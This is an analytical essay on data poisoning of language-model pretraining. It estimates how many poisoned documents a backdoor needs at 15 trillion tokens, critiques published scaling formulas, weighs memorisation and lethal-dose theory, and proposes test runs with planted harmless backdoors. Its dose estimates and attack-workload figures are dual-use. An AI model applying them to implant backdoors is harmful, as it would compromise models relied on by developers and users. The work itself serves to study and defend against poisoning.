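250 × 57.7^0.30 ≈ 840 documents

At 1,680 tokens each, 840 documents come to 1.4 million tokens, or about 0.00001% of the corpus.

The same results are also consistent with a threshold that fell from 250 documents to just over 100. Extending that trend gives about 30 documents at 15 trillion tokens. The threshold could fall because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. The power law therefore gives a range of 30 to 840 documents, and 250 is one value in that range.

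The bound holds only for the conditions of the experiment, which tested for gibberish in base models with no post-training. For a different behaviour, the threshold may already be higher in a small run. When Hu and colleagues put 2,500 documents into 100 billion tokens, their finished agent produced the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts, so a reliable version of that attack takes more than 840 documents even in a corpus far smaller than 15 trillion tokens.

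The bound also assumes that the model grows with the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 15-trillion-token run would train a model of 750 billion parameters, and many real models are much smaller. The bound counts only documents that survive filtering. If each attempt had the 0.13% chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, getting 840 documents through would take about 650,000 attempts. The bound also assumes that forgetting between exposures doesn't get much worse in longer runs. With 840 documents in 15 trillion tokens, the average gap between them is 18 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion in the largest runs so far.

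### How much depends on the curve

The data don't show that the threshold follows a power law. Several other curves pass through the same two brackets, and they diverge widely at larger token counts. The table uses the steepest version of each curve that is consistent with the results at 12 billion and 260 billion tokens.

| Growth of the threshold | Documents needed at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
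| None | 250 |
| Logarithmic | 450 |
| Power law | 840 |
| A constant plus a term proportional to the corpus | 9,200 |
| Proportional to the corpus from 260 billion tokens onwards | 14,400 |

The fourth row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to rely on the figure of 840. With D in billions of tokens, its formula is

T = 93 + 0.6 × D

This could describe an attack that needs a fixed number of documents to teach the rule and some extra ones to offset dilution by clean text. The extra documents are easy to miss in small runs because they make up only 7 of the 100 needed at 12 billion tokens. At 15 trillion, they make up nearly all of the 9,200 needed.

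Growth this steep should be visible during training, though. In a run with 500 documents, the smallest model would learn the backdoor after about a fifth of its training and the largest after about half. Souly and colleagues found that with 500 documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout training for all model sizes. This is evidence against the steepest curves, but it can't rule out gentler ones because three seeds give only a rough idea of the range.

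More precise thresholds would only partly narrow the extrapolation. Suppose new runs showed that the threshold was 200 documents, give or take 10%, at both ends of the tested range. The upper limit from the power law would drop from 840 to about 290, but the constant-plus-proportional curve would still allow 2,600, because even a tiny slope adds many documents over 15 trillion tokens. Ruling that curve out would require longer runs, not a finer grid of poison counts.

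The last row of the table gives the safest upper limit on the number of poisoned documents this attack needs, 14,400. The threshold could be higher only if it grew faster than the corpus. At 14,400 documents, the poison would be only 0.00016% of the training text, so uncertainty about how the threshold scales affects the attacker's workload more than whether the attack is conceivable.

### The published formulas

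Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that fit their fine-tuning and Pythia results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds candidate formulas from simple operations (here addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms), keeps those that fit best and modifies them over many rounds. They required an average error of about one percentage point of ASR or less, and chose the simplest formula that met their conditions.

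| Experiment | ASR with β poisoned samples in a dataset of size n |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β) |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | (2/n)^(0.9^β) |
| Resuming Pythia's pretraining | 0.0047^(0.37^β) |

In the GPT-3.5-turbo formula, the exponent 0.9^β is 1 when there is no poison, so ASR is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each poisoned sample shrinks the exponent by a tenth. As the exponent approaches zero, ASR approaches 100%. Solving for the number of samples gives

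β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR) ) / ln(1/0.9)

Dataset size appears in the formula only inside two logarithms, so it barely affects the answer. This is the formula's main result, and it matches the experiments.

The published formula doesn't match the paper's reported results. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives 32 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000, 35 in a dataset of 10,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000, but the paper reports that ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 samples. Rounding may explain the difference. A base of 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, would give 54, 59 and 63 samples, all within the reported range. If rounding is the cause, the published formula isn't precise enough to calculate a threshold.

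The Llama formula never gives an ASR above 86%, however much poison the dataset contains. But one Llama model that the team fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests.

The formula's β is almost certainly measured in batches of 1,024 sequences, although the paper defines it as the number of poisoned samples. For Pythia, the formula gives 80% success at β = 3.2 and 90% at β = 4. These can't be document counts, because the same experiments needed vastly more than three or four documents. They do match the runs with batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences, where about four batches produced a high ASR. Putting a document count into the formula would give a success rate of essentially 100% for any realistic attack.

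The Pythia formula doesn't include the dataset size n, although the stated selection rule called for a formula that does. The paper concludes that ASR in pretraining doesn't depend on dataset size. In the runs with fully poisoned batches, the amount of clean text before the poison varied about fourfold, but that range is weak support for extrapolating to trillions of tokens. Doses of several thousand poisoned sequences could also hide a small effect of clean text.

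Souly and colleagues call their results scaling trends rather than scaling laws. They acknowledge that many functions behave alike within the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or to the list of permitted operations can produce a different formula.

Extrapolating the GPT-3.5-turbo formula from 100,000 examples to 10 billion, roughly the number of documents in a very large corpus, raises the number of poisoned samples required from 37 to 44. A power law fitted to the formula's values at 1,000 and 100,000 examples gives 54 for 10 billion examples. Both increases are small compared with the effect of the learning rate, which changed the requirement from 20 to 90 samples in the same fine-tuning service. The formulas summarize the experiments, but I would not use them to forecast anything about pretraining.

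### Evidence for dilution

Research on memorisation gives more reason to expect the number of poisoned documents needed to grow with the corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude from their Hubble models that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. If poison behaved the same way, an attacker would need the 14,400 documents in the last row of the table.

Hubble's results show that more clean text weakens memorisation, but they don't show that the number of copies needed grows in proportion to the corpus. If it did, a text would need five times as many copies in the 500-billion-token run as in the 100-billion-token run to be remembered equally well. If the number grew only as the 0.30 power of the corpus size, the text would need 1.6 times as many. In both cases, the larger corpus would show weaker memorisation for the same number of copies. The dilution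 in Hubble is therefore compatible with a near-constant poison count, as long as the dilution is mild.

The Hubble models are public, so anyone could measure this shift without training a new model. The number of copies increases fourfold at each step, from 1 to 256. If the number of copies needed grows in proportion to corpus size, the curve of memorisation against copies should move by slightly more than one step between the two corpora. If it grows as the 0.30 power of corpus size, the curve should move by about a third of a step.

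Model size could explain why clean text matters more in Hubble, since it grew with the text in the main poisoning series but not in this comparison. Repetition could also explain it, because most of Hubble's inserted texts were exact copies, while the gibberish documents shared only a rule. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recovered a person's details from the name alone more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. Varied documents seem to teach something more general than a particular wording, and what they teach may be harder to dilute.

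Whether dilution is visible also depends on the measure. When Wikipedia passages were inserted four times, the probability an 8-billion-parameter model assigned to them already showed that it had trained on them. A stricter test, whether the model could reproduce the passages, showed no effect until there were 16 copies. An experimenter who used only the stricter test could miss a real effect at low doses.

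Rarity probably isn't the explanation. In the larger Hubble corpus, 256 copies are about 2 billion tokens apart on average, and in the longest poisoning runs, 250 documents were about 1 billion tokens apart.

### What dilution means for over-trained models

If more text raises the threshold and more parameters lower it, the two effects can be written into one formula:

T = k × Nᵃ × Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that b is positive and a is negative for memorised text. A constant count along the Chinchilla-optimal line means only that a and b add up to about zero, and over-training upsets that balance.

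In the 72-model experiment, the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents for all eight combinations of model size and text, which limits how large this effect could be. The next table gives the lowest and highest thresholds the formula can produce within those limits for three models trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 billion | 20 | 30 | 840 |
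| 70 billion | 214 | 22 | 1,100 |
| 8 billion | 1,900 | 8 | 3,200 |

The range is widest for the smallest model because its 1,900 tokens per parameter is about 47 times the highest ratio tested, and the experiment varied that ratio only fourfold, from 10 to 40. The lowest values require extra clean text to help the attacker, which seems unlikely, so the uncertainty is mostly on the high side. These limits also depend on the power law, and a term proportional to the size of the corpus could push the highest values well above 3,200.

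The over-trained 600-million-parameter run proposed earlier, with 250 poison documents in 1.1 trillion tokens, would have the same number of tokens per parameter as the last row. According to this table, the poisoning could fail even if the threshold grows only as a power law. Repeating the run with 1,000 and 3,200 documents would be more informative. If the poisoning failed at all three counts, that would rule out this power law and point to stronger dilution.

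In Hubble, when Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only in the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. The 75 billion clean tokens that followed were enough to erase text that had appeared up to 256 times. If 250 documents were spread across a 15-trillion-token run, the average gap between them would be 60 billion tokens, which is not much shorter. The comparison is imperfect because a frontier model is larger and trains with bigger batches, but it is a reason to doubt any curve that leaves out forgetting.

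### What the best possible defence could tolerate

There is a theoretical result that at first seems to contradict a constant poison count. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most efficient learning method needs to get a particular prediction right, and let N be the size of the training set. The conjecture is that any defence can tolerate at most on the order of

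N / n

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor.

If one in every n training examples is poisoned, a random draw of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so the learner can't count on seeing n clean ones. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, the learner can tolerate at most around 1,000 poisoned examples in a training set of a million, or around a million in a training set of a billion.

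The limit, N/n, grows in proportion to the training set, but in the experiments 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean text. Both can be true because N/n describes how much poison the best possible defence could withstand. Ordinary pretraining isn't designed as a defence and may fail with far fewer poisoned documents.

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that Wang and colleagues discuss, shows how large the difference can be. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned document can affect only the model trained on its part, so a majority of 501 models stays clean with up to 250 poison documents. With 15 trillion tokens, each model would get about 30 billion, enough for a Chinchilla-optimal model of 1.5 billion parameters. The developer would have to replace one frontier model with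 501 small ones, and no developer would accept that loss of capability. If the conjecture is right, this kind of defence is within a constant factor of the best possible, given an efficient enough learning method.

The conjecture may also help explain which attacks clean text dilutes. Wang and colleagues prove it for cases including a task in which every input has an unrelated label, so the learner can only memorise. With m equally common inputs, learning the label for one of them takes on the order of m examples. The limit is then N/m, the average number of times that input appears in the training set. Roughly, the attacker has to compete only with the clean examples of the same input.

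A trigger made of rare characters has almost no clean examples in a corpus of any size, so the number of poisoned documents needed to attach a behaviour to it should stay flat as the corpus grows. But the amount of ordinary text about two well-known brands grows with the corpus, so the amount of poison needed to outweigh it and skew a comparison between them should grow too.

This is only an analogy, because the conjecture concerns classification, and Wang and colleagues allow the attacker to remove training examples as well as add them. The evidence for the prediction is also mixed. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the shift in brand preference followed the number of poison tokens more closely than the poisoning rate, even though clean text about the brands presumably grew with the corpus. But the models grew with the corpus too, which could again have hidden some dilution. Varying the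 clean text at one model size, for both kinds of attack, would test the prediction.

### Exponents that change with the regime

Everything so far has treated b as a fixed number. A recent study of a different kind of damage gives reason to doubt that. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison harms a model's general quality on clean text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison that taught gibberish or a switch to French after a trigger, and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

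Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

They found that it roughly follows

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoning rate. (The exponent a here is unrelated to the one for model size above.) The study doesn't measure whether the trigger works, and its poisoning rates are higher than those in research on backdoors. It therefore can't supply an exponent for the threshold. Its relevance is that the exponent doesn't stay the same.

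During training, the exponent starts near 1, then falls in the smaller models and rises in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, it is higher in larger models. The largest model may distort this trend, because the paper lists 39.9 billion training tokens for it, twice what the paper's own formula gives. If the listed figure is right, this model had more training relative to its size than the others, and its exponent reflects both model size and training length.

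#### Why the exponent isn't a whole number

In a smooth problem, the exponent should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the loss rises with the square of that distance, and therefore with ε². Halder and colleagues prove this under standard assumptions and conclude that a fractional exponent requires a less well-behaved problem. They propose heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry a lot of the information, as the explanation.

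A simplified model that can be solved exactly shows how this works. The model is a linear regression with P unknown quantities, called coordinates, and D examples, each of which gives information about one coordinate. The learner caps the influence of extreme examples. Raising the cap keeps more of the useful rare data but lets poison do more damage. Choosing the best cap for each poisoning rate produces a power law. A parameter q describes the tail of the data, with lower values meaning more extreme examples.

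The exponent depends on how much data there is for each coordinate:

| Data per coordinate | Exponent | With q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed as the poisoning rate falls towards zero | q / (q + 2) | 0.5 |
| Becomes unlimited before the poisoning rate falls | 2 − 2/q | 1 |

With only a few examples per coordinate, one poisoned example ruins the coordinate it hits, because there is too little clean data to outweigh it. Lowering the poisoning rate then reduces the number of coordinates hit, but not the damage to each one. With plenty of data, every coordinate has both clean and poisoned examples, so lowering the rate weakens the poison everywhere. In simulations with q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as the data per coordinate fell.

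#### What this means for a forecast

Suppose an experimenter measures the damage at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and wants to predict it at 0.00001%, which is 10,000 times lower. The damage would be 10,000 times smaller with an exponent of 1, but only 100 times smaller with an exponent of 0.5. If the experimenter measured only rates where the exponent is 1, the data would not show that it is smaller at lower rates.

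Halder and colleagues apply this warning to their own results, writing that the power law they observed need not hold at arbitrarily small poisoning rates and that this range needs further experiments. The link between their simplified model and real language models depends on assumptions they have not yet established. The damage they study also differs from the number of documents needed to implant a backdoor. Their warning is still relevant to backdoors, because an exponent fitted between 12 billion and 260 billion tokens is established only for that range and could change if the poison and the clean text interact differently outside it.

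A rare trigger loosely resembles a coordinate with almost no clean data, where each poisoned example keeps its full effect, while a popular topic resembles a coordinate with plenty of clean data. The lethal dose conjecture suggested the same distinction using quite different mathematics. Neither theory was built to describe backdoors in language models, so their agreement is a reason to run the experiment but not evidence of how it would turn out.

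### Checking the forecast in a full-size run

Only a very large run can settle how far the threshold grows. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own models, which would test this directly, and developers could use the forecasts above to choose the doses. A developer training a large model on 15 trillion tokens could plant four unrelated behaviours, each with its own trigger and dose: 250, 840, 3,200 and 14,400 documents.

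If the behaviour planted with 250 documents appeared, the constant count would have held over a further 58-fold increase in text. If only the behaviours planted with 3,200 or more appeared, the power law would have failed for a model of Chinchilla-optimal size, though it could still hold for a heavily over-trained one. If none appeared, either the number of documents needed would have grown faster than the corpus, or something in the pipeline would have removed the poison. The developer could distinguish these two explanations only by adding some of the documents after filtering.

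The comparison between doses would mean little unless the four behaviours were about equally easy to implant. The developer could check this beforehand by finding the threshold for each in small models. At 1,680 tokens per document, the documents for all four would total 31 million tokens, or 0.0002% of the corpus. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability when their insertions made up 0.08% of their corpus, so any loss here should be negligible.

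Canaries would be a useful addition because they give a graded result, whereas a backdoor that fails gives only a yes or no. The developer could generate a large set of made-up strings, insert a random selection between 1 and 256 times each, and hold back the rest for comparison. The difference in probability between inserted and held-back strings would show how strongly the model remembered them at each number of copies. Repeating this with the same strings in a small model would show how much the larger run diluted them. With hundreds of canaries, even a single run can reveal a small change. Canaries can't show whether a behaviour would survive, since memorising a string is easier than learning a rule, so the two tests work best together.

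The developer should also test the planted behaviours before and after post-training. Hu and colleagues saw no sign that their attack was levelling off as models grew to 4 billion parameters, and they consider the most consequential open question to be whether persistence follows any known scaling law. A full-size run would give researchers a first data point far outside the range of the small experiments, which they could use to test every curve in the first table.
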